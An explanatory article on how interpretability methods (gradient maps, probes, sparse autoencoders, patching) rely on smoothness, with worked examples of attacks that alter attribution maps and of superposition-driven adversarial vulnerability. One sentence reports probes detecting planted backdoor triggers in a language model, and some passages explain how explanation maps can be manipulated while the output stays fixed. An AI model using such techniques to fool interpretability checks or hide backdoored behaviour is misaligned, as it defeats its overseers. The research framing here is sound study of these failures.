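# The smoothness assumption in activation-based explanations of neural networks, and where it fails

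## What do activation-based explanations assume about smoothness?

An activation-based explanation accounts for a neural network's behaviour using its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers study these numbers because a trained network's weights come without annotation, and behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish two networks that give the same answers for different reasons. Their methods vary, but nearly all assume that a network handles two inputs, or two internal states, alike if they are close together. This assumption is usually called "smoothness", but the word covers several different properties, and a network can have one of them while lacking another.

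### Layers, activations and explanations

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds another list b and applies a simple nonlinear function ρ to each entry, which gives ρ(Wh + b). The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation. An activation with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between any two such activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer takes a running vector, the residual stream, as input and adds its result to it.

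*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways of turning these numbers into explanations. An attribution map scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, for its contribution to the output. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a single input number changes. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the input from an activation h. Its direction φ in activation space is a candidate feature, and the inner product φ·h measures how strongly that feature is present. In one case, linear probes predicted whether a trigger planted in a language model would set off the model's hidden behaviour, with an AUROC above 99 per cent (guessing gives 50).

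A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This helps if networks store more features than their layers have dimensions (superposition), as many researchers suspect. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Researchers can look for a circuit by patching, which means replacing some activations with other values, often from a different input, and checking whether the behaviour changes.

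Each of these methods relies on points being close together. A gradient map uses a straight-line approximation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) writes the score of a class near an input x₀ as f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + w·(x − x₀), where w is the gradient at x₀. The entries of w are meaningful importance scores only where this approximation stays close to the true score. Researchers fit a probe on a finite sample of activations and then trust it on new ones nearby. An SAE is trained to minimize the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for using many dictionary entries, so a reconstruction counts as good when it is close to the original, regardless of how the remaining error affects later layers. Barez and colleagues list a further check for this, which is to substitute the reconstruction for the original and measure how much of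 the model's performance survives. But that check averages over a test corpus, so it can hide individual inputs on which a small error does great damage.

Patching combines activations from different inputs, which can put the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. The result supports inferring a circuit only if the later layers treat that state as they treat natural ones. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe one such condition, that a patch must not activate parallel pathways that are dormant in normal use. Of the ten papers they checked on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods, none had a section devoted to such conditions, six discussed them in part and four did not discuss them at all. Their wider audit of thirty papers had similar results but used only titles, abstracts and basic metadata, so it is weak evidence about the full texts.

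Papers occasionally state the assumption outright. *Engineering Sentience* (2025) describes every layer of a deep network as "a smooth representation space" in which the Euclidean distance between two activity patterns gives their degree of similarity, and it connects this smoothness with networks' ability to handle new inputs. The connection is partly justified, since a network that performs well on new inputs must treat many neighbouring inputs alike. But it can still treat some neighbours differently, and these may include the neighbours of the one input whose classification or other decision is being explained.

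### Three links that can fail separately

Let h(x) stand for the activation that some layer computes for the input x, g for everything the later layers do, so that the output is g(h(x)), and E for the explanation that a researcher attaches to an activation. The smoothness assumption then splits into three claims:

- the encoding link: close inputs give close activations;
- the processing link: the later layers process close activations alike;
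- the explanation link: close activations receive the same explanation, or nearly the same.

The encoding link can fail even when a network's output is stable. If the early part of a network multiplies its input by 1,000 and the later part divides by 1,000, the output equals the input, but two inputs 0.01 apart have activations 10 apart. A researcher who judged similarity by the distance between activations would class those inputs as unrelated. The processing link can also fail. If a later neuron computes 1,000 × max(0, a − 1) from an activation a, then activations of 0.98 and 0.99 both give zero, while activations of 1.00 and 1.01, which are the same distance apart, give zero and 10.

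The explanation link depends on the tool as well as on the network. A linear probe always preserves it, because the score φ·h can change by at most the length of φ times the distance the activation moves. The probe's stability doesn't show that the later layers are stable, since they may respond sharply to a shift that barely changes the score. Some SAEs break the explanation link by design. In a JumpReLU SAE, each dictionary entry has a threshold and stays at zero until its reading exceeds it. With a threshold of 1, a reading of 0.999 leaves the entry out of the explanation, and a reading of 1.001 includes it at 1.001. Top-k SAEs, which keep only the k largest readings, swap entries just as suddenly when two readings at the cut-off change places.

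Closeness between inputs is hard to define for language, because text changes in whole words or characters. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) remark in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this makes robustness measures hard to apply to text. Activations inside the network do have distances between them, so the processing and explanation links can still be measured.

### Lipschitz constants and smooth gradients

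Mathematics has two standard ways to make "close in, close out" exact, and Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, state them side by side as separate assumptions. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

for every pair of inputs x and y. It is the greatest factor by which f can stretch a distance. A smooth gradient puts the same kind of limit on the slope: |∇f(x) − ∇f(y)| ≤ K|x − y| for some fixed K, where ∇f is the gradient.

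The absolute value f(x) = |x| is Lipschitz but does not have a smooth gradient. Its outputs are never farther apart than its inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. However, its gradient is −1 everywhere to the left of zero and +1 everywhere to the right. The points −0.001 and +0.001 are 0.002 apart and have the same output, but their gradients differ by 2, which is a ratio of 1,000. The ratio grows without limit as the points approach zero from opposite sides, so no K works. On a bounded region, a smooth gradient always guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant, so it is the stronger condition there.

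The function |x| in this example is itself a small neural network, because it equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The function max(0, z), or ReLU, is a very common choice for ρ. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) describes how each ReLU neuron in the first layer cuts the input space in two along a flat surface, and how neurons in later layers cut the pieces further. According to *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), this produces a finite number of convex pieces, and on each piece the network computes a single linear rule Wx + b with its own W and b. The network is continuous because the values of neighboring pieces agree where they meet, but its gradient generally jumps there because the pieces have different slopes.

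*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the function max(x₁, x₂), which a two-layer ReLU network computes exactly, to show how an abrupt change in the gradient affects an explanation. At the input (1.00, 0.99), the gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient map gives all the credit to x₁. At (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1) and the map gives all the credit to x₂. Both maps are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of explanations assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. The example counts against this assumption, because the inputs are nearly identical and the outputs are equal, yet a different variable determines each output.

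*Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) concludes that no uniform bound on the change of the gradient can hold for a ReLU network once inputs may cross the borders between pieces, however deep the network and however well it trains. The network can still be stable without such a bound, as |x| shows. Many recent language models instead use smooth variants of ReLU, such as SwiGLU in Llama 3, which replace the jump in the gradient with a gradual change. A finite K then exists on any bounded region, but large weights can make it arbitrarily large. Myana and colleagues note that both constants are generally intractable to compute for deep networks.

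### Adversarial examples and the decision boundary

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie. The label changes abruptly at this boundary, even if the scores change gradually. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) explains that the boundary consists of flat segments in a ReLU network.

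An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network's output changes although the right answer does not. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) illustrates this with a picture of a stop sign to which an attacker adds a faint pattern. Any driver would still see a stop sign, but the classifier labels it a yield sign. In symbols, the attacker adds a change τ to the input x to get x′ = x + τ, with |τ| < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier. This formula leaves out the requirement that the right answer stay the same. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) includes it by requiring that people do not notice the change, so that the true class stays the same, while the predicted class differs.

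Such examples do not require jumps or kinks in the scores. Suppose a score is a linear function of an image with 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers, and the gradient for each number has size 0.001. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 1.5. The function is perfectly smooth and its Lipschitz constant is only about 0.39, but the tiny shifts add up to a Euclidean distance of about 3.9. Two images that look the same can therefore be far apart in the distance used to calculate the constant, so a bound on sensitivity is of little use unless we know which distance it uses.

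Liu and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, relies on the same straight-line approximation as a gradient explanation. It moves every input number up or down by a fixed amount ε, according to the sign of the gradient of the loss (the training error). For the usual loss, that gradient points exactly opposite to the explanation vector w, so an explanation of what supports a prediction also shows how to change the input to overturn it. An adversarial example breaks the chain from input to output, but it does not show by itself whether the encoding link or the processing link failed.

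### Soundness over a neighbourhood

An explanation amounts to a claim about the network, for instance that only the pixels of the animal's face matter to the label "dog". The claim is sound over a neighbourhood if it holds for every input in that neighbourhood, such as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than one per cent. A single counterexample refutes soundness. A claim that holds for the original image and a thousand sampled neighbours may still fail for the next one, so no finite number of successes is enough to establish soundness. To do that, researchers need a certificate, which is either a proof or a statistical guarantee with a stated error rate.

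In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) define explainer astuteness as the probability that two inputs within a distance r of each other receive explanations that differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. They give the example of two patients with identical symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis from a model, where a clinician would expect the same factors to explain both diagnoses. They prove that if a model obeys a Lipschitz bound on most pairs of nearby inputs, several popular attribution methods have a guaranteed minimum astuteness. Astuteness compares explanations only with one another, not with the model, so an explainer can score well even if all its explanations misdescribe the model.

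### Stable, readable or true

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. It is readable if people can follow it and find it convincing. It is true (usually called "faithful") if it correctly describes what the network computes.

An explainer that returns the same heatmap for every image is perfectly stable, however wrong it is, as Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) observe in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*. Its heatmap carries no information about the network. Serious methods can also become less informative as they become more stable. Myana and colleagues divide the credit among pixels with weights that depend on a temperature τ. As τ grows, their bound on the instability caused by shifting weights falls in proportion to 1/τ, but the weights approach uniformity, and a map that gives each pixel an equal share distinguishes nothing. With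 a well-chosen τ, their maps were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. On tests of fidelity, which remove or restore pixels in order of their scores, the average lead was only 0.44 per cent. Those tests register only the ranking of the pixels and so miss some differences. Even so, the results suggest that stability and fidelity can vary almost independently.

Readability is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary tool that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlighted words played no part in producing those answers. Studies of user performance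 therefore cannot measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can assess it only through proxies, which give different results across tasks and models.

Researchers disagree about whether stability is even evidence that an explanation is true. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that it is, and that a robust interpretation should help to uncover the causes of a model's behaviour. The constant heatmap shows that stability alone is not enough. There is a stronger case for treating instability as evidence of error. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model it describes, its worst error under small changes of the input is at least the gap between the two sensitivities.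 For example, the max function's map at (1.00, 0.99) is (1, 0). This is exact for tiny changes, but it predicts that raising x₂ by 0.05 will do nothing, when the output actually rises by 0.04.

Using this as a test requires knowing how sensitive the model itself is, because an explanation may vary when either the tool or the network is erratic. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) stresses that the explanation can be more or less sensitive than the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, think the right response depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for a fault needs the explanation to include the erratic background pixels, since the network uses them. A scientist studying the phenomenon behind the data has reason to leave them out, and may need an explanation that is more stable than the model.

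## How can an attribution map change when the prediction does not?

Two neighbouring inputs can have almost the same class score but very different gradients, just as two points on opposite sides of a ridge can be at the same height but slope in opposite directions. A gradient map can therefore change greatly while the label stays the same and the network's confidence in it barely changes.

### From a class score to a map

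To make a gradient map, a researcher runs an image through the network, then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule to find the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to each input value. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and researchers often add up their absolute values to get one number for the pixel.

Several methods modify this recipe. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, and multiplies the average by the input minus the baseline. The scores add up to the network's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Guided backpropagation sets negative derivatives to zero on the way back through the network.

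Grad-CAM works with activations instead of pixels. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes it as a way to roughly locate the part of an image that supports a class. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, each recording where a pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer. It weights each channel by the derivative of the class score, averaged over that channel's grid. It then adds up the weighted channels, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

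A Grad-CAM map can change because the activations move or because the later layers respond to them differently. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, only an average and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM's weights for a given class are the same for every image and only the activations can change the map. VGG-16, an older classifier, has several nonlinear layers after that point, so the Grad-CAM weights can change too. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching in language models, also depends on the slope of the later layers.

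### How curvature moves the map

Let f be the class score, x the input and d a small step. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives, whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th slope changes as the j-th input number rises. Then

∇f(x + d) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hd

f(x + d) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·d + ½ d·Hd

If d is at right angles to the gradient, the first-order change in the output, ∇f(x)·d, is zero. If the gradient also changes at a rate c along d, the map changes by c|d| and the output by only ½c|d|². For a step of length 0.01, the change in the map is 200 times the change in the output. An image of 150,528 numbers has 150,527 independent directions at right angles to its gradient, and an attacker needs high curvature in only one of them.

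The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 50(x₁ − x₂)² is a simple example. The rows of its Hessian H are (100, −100) and (−100, 100), so the step d = (0.01, −0.01) changes the gradient by Hd = (2, −2).

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.51, 0.49) | 1.02 | (3, −1) | (1.02, 0) |

The output rises by 2 per cent. The gradient map gave both inputs equal credit before the step, but afterwards it shows x₂ counting against the class, and integrated gradients moves all the credit to x₁. If we replace 50 with 500 and take a step a tenth as long, the gradient changes just as much but the output rises by only 0.002.

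In a ReLU network, H is zero within each linear piece, so an attacker cannot use Hd as a guide. Attackers usually get around this by temporarily replacing ReLU with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) shows that in a network with a single unit, the gradient changes by at most the largest second derivative of the unit's activation function times |w|²|d|, where w is the unit's weight vector. The largest second derivative of softplus is β/4, so with |w| = 1 the bound is 25|d| at β = 100 and 0.25|d| at β = 1.

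### The first attacks on maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for image changes that altered the attribution map but kept the label. They took 512 photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, and allowed each input value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack changed each image in 300 small steps, each chosen to make the map less like the original, and kept the most different map for which the label was unchanged. One version lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third drew importance to a chosen region. In one photograph, which the network still classified as a trailer truck, the altered map highlighted a cloud above the truck.

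Even random noise disturbed the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in that group for simple gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. The visible damage was smaller than this figure suggests, because the noise mostly disturbed local detail and left the overall shape of the map in place. The deliberate attacks moved the whole highlighted area. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, but still vulnerable.

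Ghorbani and colleagues trace the weakness partly to the number of inputs. In a one-unit model, g(w·x), shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes each importance score by a fraction proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If |w| = 1 and the weights are all equal in size, that sum is about 55 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image and 388 for a 224 by 224 one. The attacks worked less well on the small CIFAR-10 images, although the network there was also different. But the one-unit model can't explain how importance moves from a truck to a cloud, because the shift changes every score by the same factor and so leaves the relative importance of the pixels the same. Moving importance between regions takes at least two units with different weights.

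In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and chose what the new map should look like. For each of six attribution methods, they drew 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs. They adjusted one photograph in each pair to minimize the squared distance between its map and the other photograph's map, plus a penalty on any change in the network's output. In one case a picture of a dog received the map of a cat, and in another the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Every predicted label stayed the same, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. The attack worked about as well on three other networks.

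Their theoretical account starts from the set of all inputs with the same output, which forms a surface in input space. The gradient is at right angles to this surface, so its direction turns as the surface bends. For a softplus network whose gradient never gets too close to zero in the region, they prove that

|n(p) − n(q)| ≤ |λ| D(p, q) ≤ βC D(p, q)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and q are two inputs on the surface, D is the distance between them along the surface, λ is the surface's greatest curvature in the region, and C depends on the weights. If the surface is folded, D can be much larger than the straight-line distance, so two images that look identical may have very different maps. For a ReLU network, β is in effect infinite, so the theorem gives no bound.

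Dombrowski and colleagues also used β to make maps harder to manipulate. They kept the ReLU network for the prediction but computed its map from a copy with softplus units and a β of about 1. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful. However, the copy is a different function from the ReLU network. When they attacked DenseNet-121, they had to start from a β of 30 instead of 10, because maps from smoother copies no longer resembled those of the ReLU network.

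### Averaging over noise and penalizing curvature

SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the network's gradients over many copies of the input, each with different random noise, without changing the network itself. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that with Gaussian noise this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of f. Dombrowski and colleagues show that for a single ReLU unit, SmoothGrad is also nearly equivalent to replacing the ReLU with softplus. SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 gradient computations, while softplus takes one.

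Averaging removes variation that is finer than the noise. For |x| at −0.001 and +0.001, where the gradients are −1 and +1, SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives about −0.008 and +0.008. These two values are close to each other, but neither is the slope of |x| at its point. Averaging makes no difference in the two-input example above, because the gradient there changes at a constant rate, so the noise cancels out.

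*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* calls a map locally robust if, within some radius of the input, it changes by at most λ times the distance moved. For a plain gradient map, this is the smooth-gradient condition with K = λ. The paper's first theorem states that λ is at most proportional to the network's local Lipschitz constant L. However, its proof gives a bound of 2L divided by the distance between the two inputs, which grows without limit as they approach each other. So L limits the total change in the gradient but not how suddenly it can change, as in the |x| example.

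The paper's second theorem is sound and covers SmoothGrad. If the output of f always lies between −F and F, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then λ ≤ 2F/σ² everywhere. More noise strengthens this guarantee, but it is weak for images. The same assumptions already limit every smoothed gradient to a length of about 0.8F/σ, so the theorem adds information only for steps shorter than about 0.8σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.2, a step of that length, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, changes each by a tenth of a grey level. The attacks in the paper's experiments changed them by up to 16 levels.

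SmoothGrad nevertheless helped against those attacks, at least on large images. The experiments measured the angle between the maps before and after an attack on the most important pixels, and combined the results for four attack strengths into one score, where lower is better. On ImageNet the score fell from 0.93 for plain gradients to 0.49 for SmoothGrad, but on CIFAR-10 it fell only from 0.70 to 0.62. Averaging over uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise did better on ImageNet (0.41) and worse on CIFAR-10 (0.67).

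The other remedy in the paper is a training penalty on curvature. A third theorem states that, to a first approximation, the gradient within a radius δ changes by at most δ times the largest eigenvalue of H in absolute value, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The penalty adds a multiple of this eigenvalue, calculated for the training loss, to that loss. For ReLU networks, the paper uses a formula that treats the network as linear around each training image. The penalty therefore does not measure the jumps in the gradient between linear pieces, though it can make them smaller by shrinking the gradients on both sides. The penalty lowered the score for plain gradients on CIFAR-10 from 0.70 to 0.45. A competing penalty, aimed at integrated gradients, reached 0.12, but the network trained with it classified only 49.5 per cent of its training images correctly.

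### Whether the network's reasoning changed

If the network relies on different pixels after the attack, an accurate map has to change. Ghorbani and colleagues accept this. They think the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that the fragility is a property of the network. The two-input example supports this view because both of its gradients are exact.

This defence supports only a claim about tiny changes to one particular image. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software highlights part of a pathology image as the reason for a cancer diagnosis. The doctor may then examine that part, take a biopsy there or look for similar features in other patients. All of these uses assume that the highlighted part would also matter in an indistinguishable image, which an exact gradient does not guarantee.

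The defence also fails for methods that alter the gradient. Guided backpropagation discards negative derivatives, so its map is generally not the slope of the network's score at either image. Vadillo and colleagues report that some researchers attribute changes in the map to a gap between explanation and prediction rather than to the shape of the decision boundary. That diagnosis fits methods like guided backpropagation better.

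A correct gradient may also have little to do with the network's behaviour on real images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) assumes that real data lie on a thin surface in the space of possible inputs. It uses a theorem that a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any derivatives perpendicular to the surface. Two networks could therefore agree on every real image and still have very different gradient maps. Each map would be correct for its own network, but the maps would differ only because the networks treat inputs that never occur differently.

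Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, treat the objection as a criticism of how researchers test attribution methods. They argue that images that look similar to people may not be similar to the network. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half the images with noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85 per cent with noise of 0.06. They therefore compare maps only between nearby images with similar scores for the predicted class. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't account for the earlier attacks, since Dombrowski and colleagues kept the output almost constant and still replaced the map. It is also loose in practice. The images that Kiourti and colleagues display have scores up to 5 apart, and a difference of 5 can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150. Even if the scores were equal, the network might have computed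 them differently, as the max function showed.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Current methods still have the problem. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists continuity and a finite Lipschitz constant as stability requirements for attribution maps, and reports that plain gradient maps fail both in practice. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* also calls sensitivity to small input changes a common problem of attribution methods, and proposes certified maps in response.

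Kiourti and colleagues tested eight methods, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured by setting random groups of pixels to a neutral value and checking whether the output fell more when those pixels had higher scores. Integrated gradients was less stable but more faithful. The fidelity test blanks out half the pixels of the smaller images, and the network may behave unusually on such input. Still, the |x| example would lead us to expect this result, since averaging makes attributions more stable by describing a blurred version of the function.

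Bhusal and colleagues compared training methods on three image datasets, using 1,000 test images from each. They added noise to the images and counted only those that kept their label. With ordinary training, the maps still deteriorated quickly as the noise increased. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, slowed this. But it worsened a second measure, the change in the map divided by the change in the output. For plain gradients on a clothing-image dataset, this ratio rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Part of the rise may come from steadier outputs, which make the divisor smaller.

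Adding a block that blurs the activations of an early layer during adversarial training then brought the ratio down to 11.77. It improved the ratio on the other two datasets as well, but never to the level of the ordinary network. The 65 graduate students who judged the maps nonetheless preferred the blurred version. They rated it 3.33 on average, against 2.08 for maps from the ordinary network, on a five-point scale for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. All the networks were convolutional image classifiers of moderate size, so the results may not carry over to transformers.

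## Why do overlapping features make activations easy to disturb?

Small input changes can disturb even a purely linear network if it stores many features in few dimensions. Each feature then adds a little to the readings of others, and someone who chooses the input can make these small additions accumulate. This problem does not depend on curvature, which can make attribution maps unstable. A purely linear network has no curvature, so its gradient map is the same at every input.

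### Reading one feature among many

Many interpretability methods assume that an activation h is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of that feature in the input:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_d v_d

Here d is the number of features, v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and a_i is its strength. In a language model, one feature might be that the text is in French. To read feature j, we take the inner product of its direction with the activation. Since v_j·v_j = 1, the result is

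v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the value we want, and the sum is interference. The interference is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions, so a network with more than m features must let some of them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this arrangement superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also require that some decoder can approximately recover the strengths, since otherwise the network has lost the features.

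A neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features at right angles to each other but diagonal to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere with each other.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it. The output was ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the list, the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a learned bias. When five features were always active, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were usually zero, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, sometimes with all five pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

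Sparse features can overlap with limited interference for two reasons. Few features are active at once, so the interference sum has few terms. ReLU also removes negative interference, and a negative bias removes small positive interference, though the bias lowers the readings of active features by the same amount.

Suppose 100 features each overlap the target feature by 0.05, and the bias is −0.2. An ordinary input that activates two of them at strength 1 adds 0.1 to the target's reading, which the bias removes. If someone instead makes a small change to all 100, raising each by 0.1, they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, and 0.3 remains after the bias even though the target feature itself has not changed. Elhage and colleagues tested this kind of attack on their toy networks, using changes at most a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three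 times as vulnerable.

As with the image pixels earlier, how sensitive the target's reading appears depends on how distance is measured. Before the bias, the reading can move six times as far as any single feature does. But overlap raises the reading's Euclidean Lipschitz constant only from 1 to √(1 + 100 × 0.05²), or about 1.12, so the constant is a poor indicator of vulnerability to this attack.

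### How much overlap is unavoidable

A network can choose its directions well, but it cannot avoid overlap altogether. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d greater than m, the squared overlaps satisfy

Σ (v_i·v_j)² ≥ d(d − m)/m, summed over all i and j with i ≠ j.

Shi and colleagues give a short proof. The inner products v_i·v_j form a d by d matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions, so their squares add up to at least d²/m. For this matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d²/m − d for the off-diagonal entries, which is the bound.

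Dividing by d gives the average total squared overlap per feature, which is at least (d − m)/m. Elhage and colleagues use a feature's total to measure how much it shares its direction. If the total is 1 or more, some combination of other features can activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself. The average is at least 1 when there are twice as many features as dimensions.

Language models have far more token directions at their output than dimensions to hold them. Llama 3 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and must score more than 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own direction. When these directions are rescaled to length 1, the squared overlaps between one token's direction and all the others add up to at least 30 on average. Spread evenly, that is an overlap of only about 0.015 between any two tokens, so a researcher who compared directions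 only in pairs could miss the combined interference.

A probe can reduce interference by reading a feature along a direction other than the feature's own. Suppose that d features, represented in m dimensions, vary independently around zero with variance σ². Reading each along its own direction gives a total squared error of at least σ²d(d − m)/m, while Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readings still leave an error of σ²(d − m). With twice as many features as dimensions, the second error is half the first method's minimum.

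### Different inputs with the same activation

Nonlinear decoders can do much better on average when inputs are sparse, but they can still fail on rare inputs. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. The activation is a₁ − a₂, and a decoder built from ReLUs interprets a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. If each feature is independently present 1 per cent of the time, this decoder explains about 99 per cent of the variance of each. It fails only when both are present, which happens on average once in 10,000 inputs, but someone who can choose the input can make it happen every time.

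Three features in a plane show the same problem more clearly. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, each pair has an inner product of −½. When only the first feature is active, at strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and recovers the input exactly. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, their readings are only ½ each. When all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none are active. No decoder can distinguish these two inputs, so the error grows without limit as the shared strength rises.

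An explanation based on that zero activation would be the same for both inputs, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. The smoothness assumption does not rule this out, because the two inputs can be far apart.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether adversarial attacks exploit interference. They designed a classification task whose right answer they could recalculate after any change to the input. Each of k classes has its own group of input numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and the right class is the one whose group has the largest total. The network compresses the input x to m numbers, h = W_e x, with m smaller than k, and computes the class scores from h with a second matrix. Its accuracy exceeded 95 per cent. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the predicted class but not the right class.

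Let w_s and w_t be the directions along which the network reads the scores of the right class s and the attacker's target t. The target leads by (w_t − w_s)·h. A change δ in the input moves the activation by W_e δ, so it raises the lead by

(w_t − w_s)·W_e δ = δ·W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

For a δ of fixed length, this is greatest when δ points in the same direction as W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s), so each input number should change in proportion to the inner product of its own direction with w_t − w_s. If all the class directions were at right angles, only the inputs for s and t would change, but when directions overlap, changes to the inputs for other classes can also contribute.

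One of the arrangements that Stevinson and colleagues analyse puts three classes in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. With one input number per class and the same directions for storing and reading, adding a little evidence for class 3 changes the prediction from class 2 to class 1:

| Input for classes 1, 2, 3 | Right class | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
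| 0.8, 1.0, 0 | 2 | 0.80, 1.00, −0.14 | 2 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 0.2 | 2 | 0.94, 0.86, 0.06 | 1 |

The third direction overlaps positively with the first and negatively with the second, so evidence for class 3 counts for class 1 and against class 2.

Stevinson and colleagues searched for attacks without using the formula. They ran projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient while keeping the total change within a limit. They then compared the successful attacks with the predicted direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with thirty classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with ninety classes in thirty dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions.

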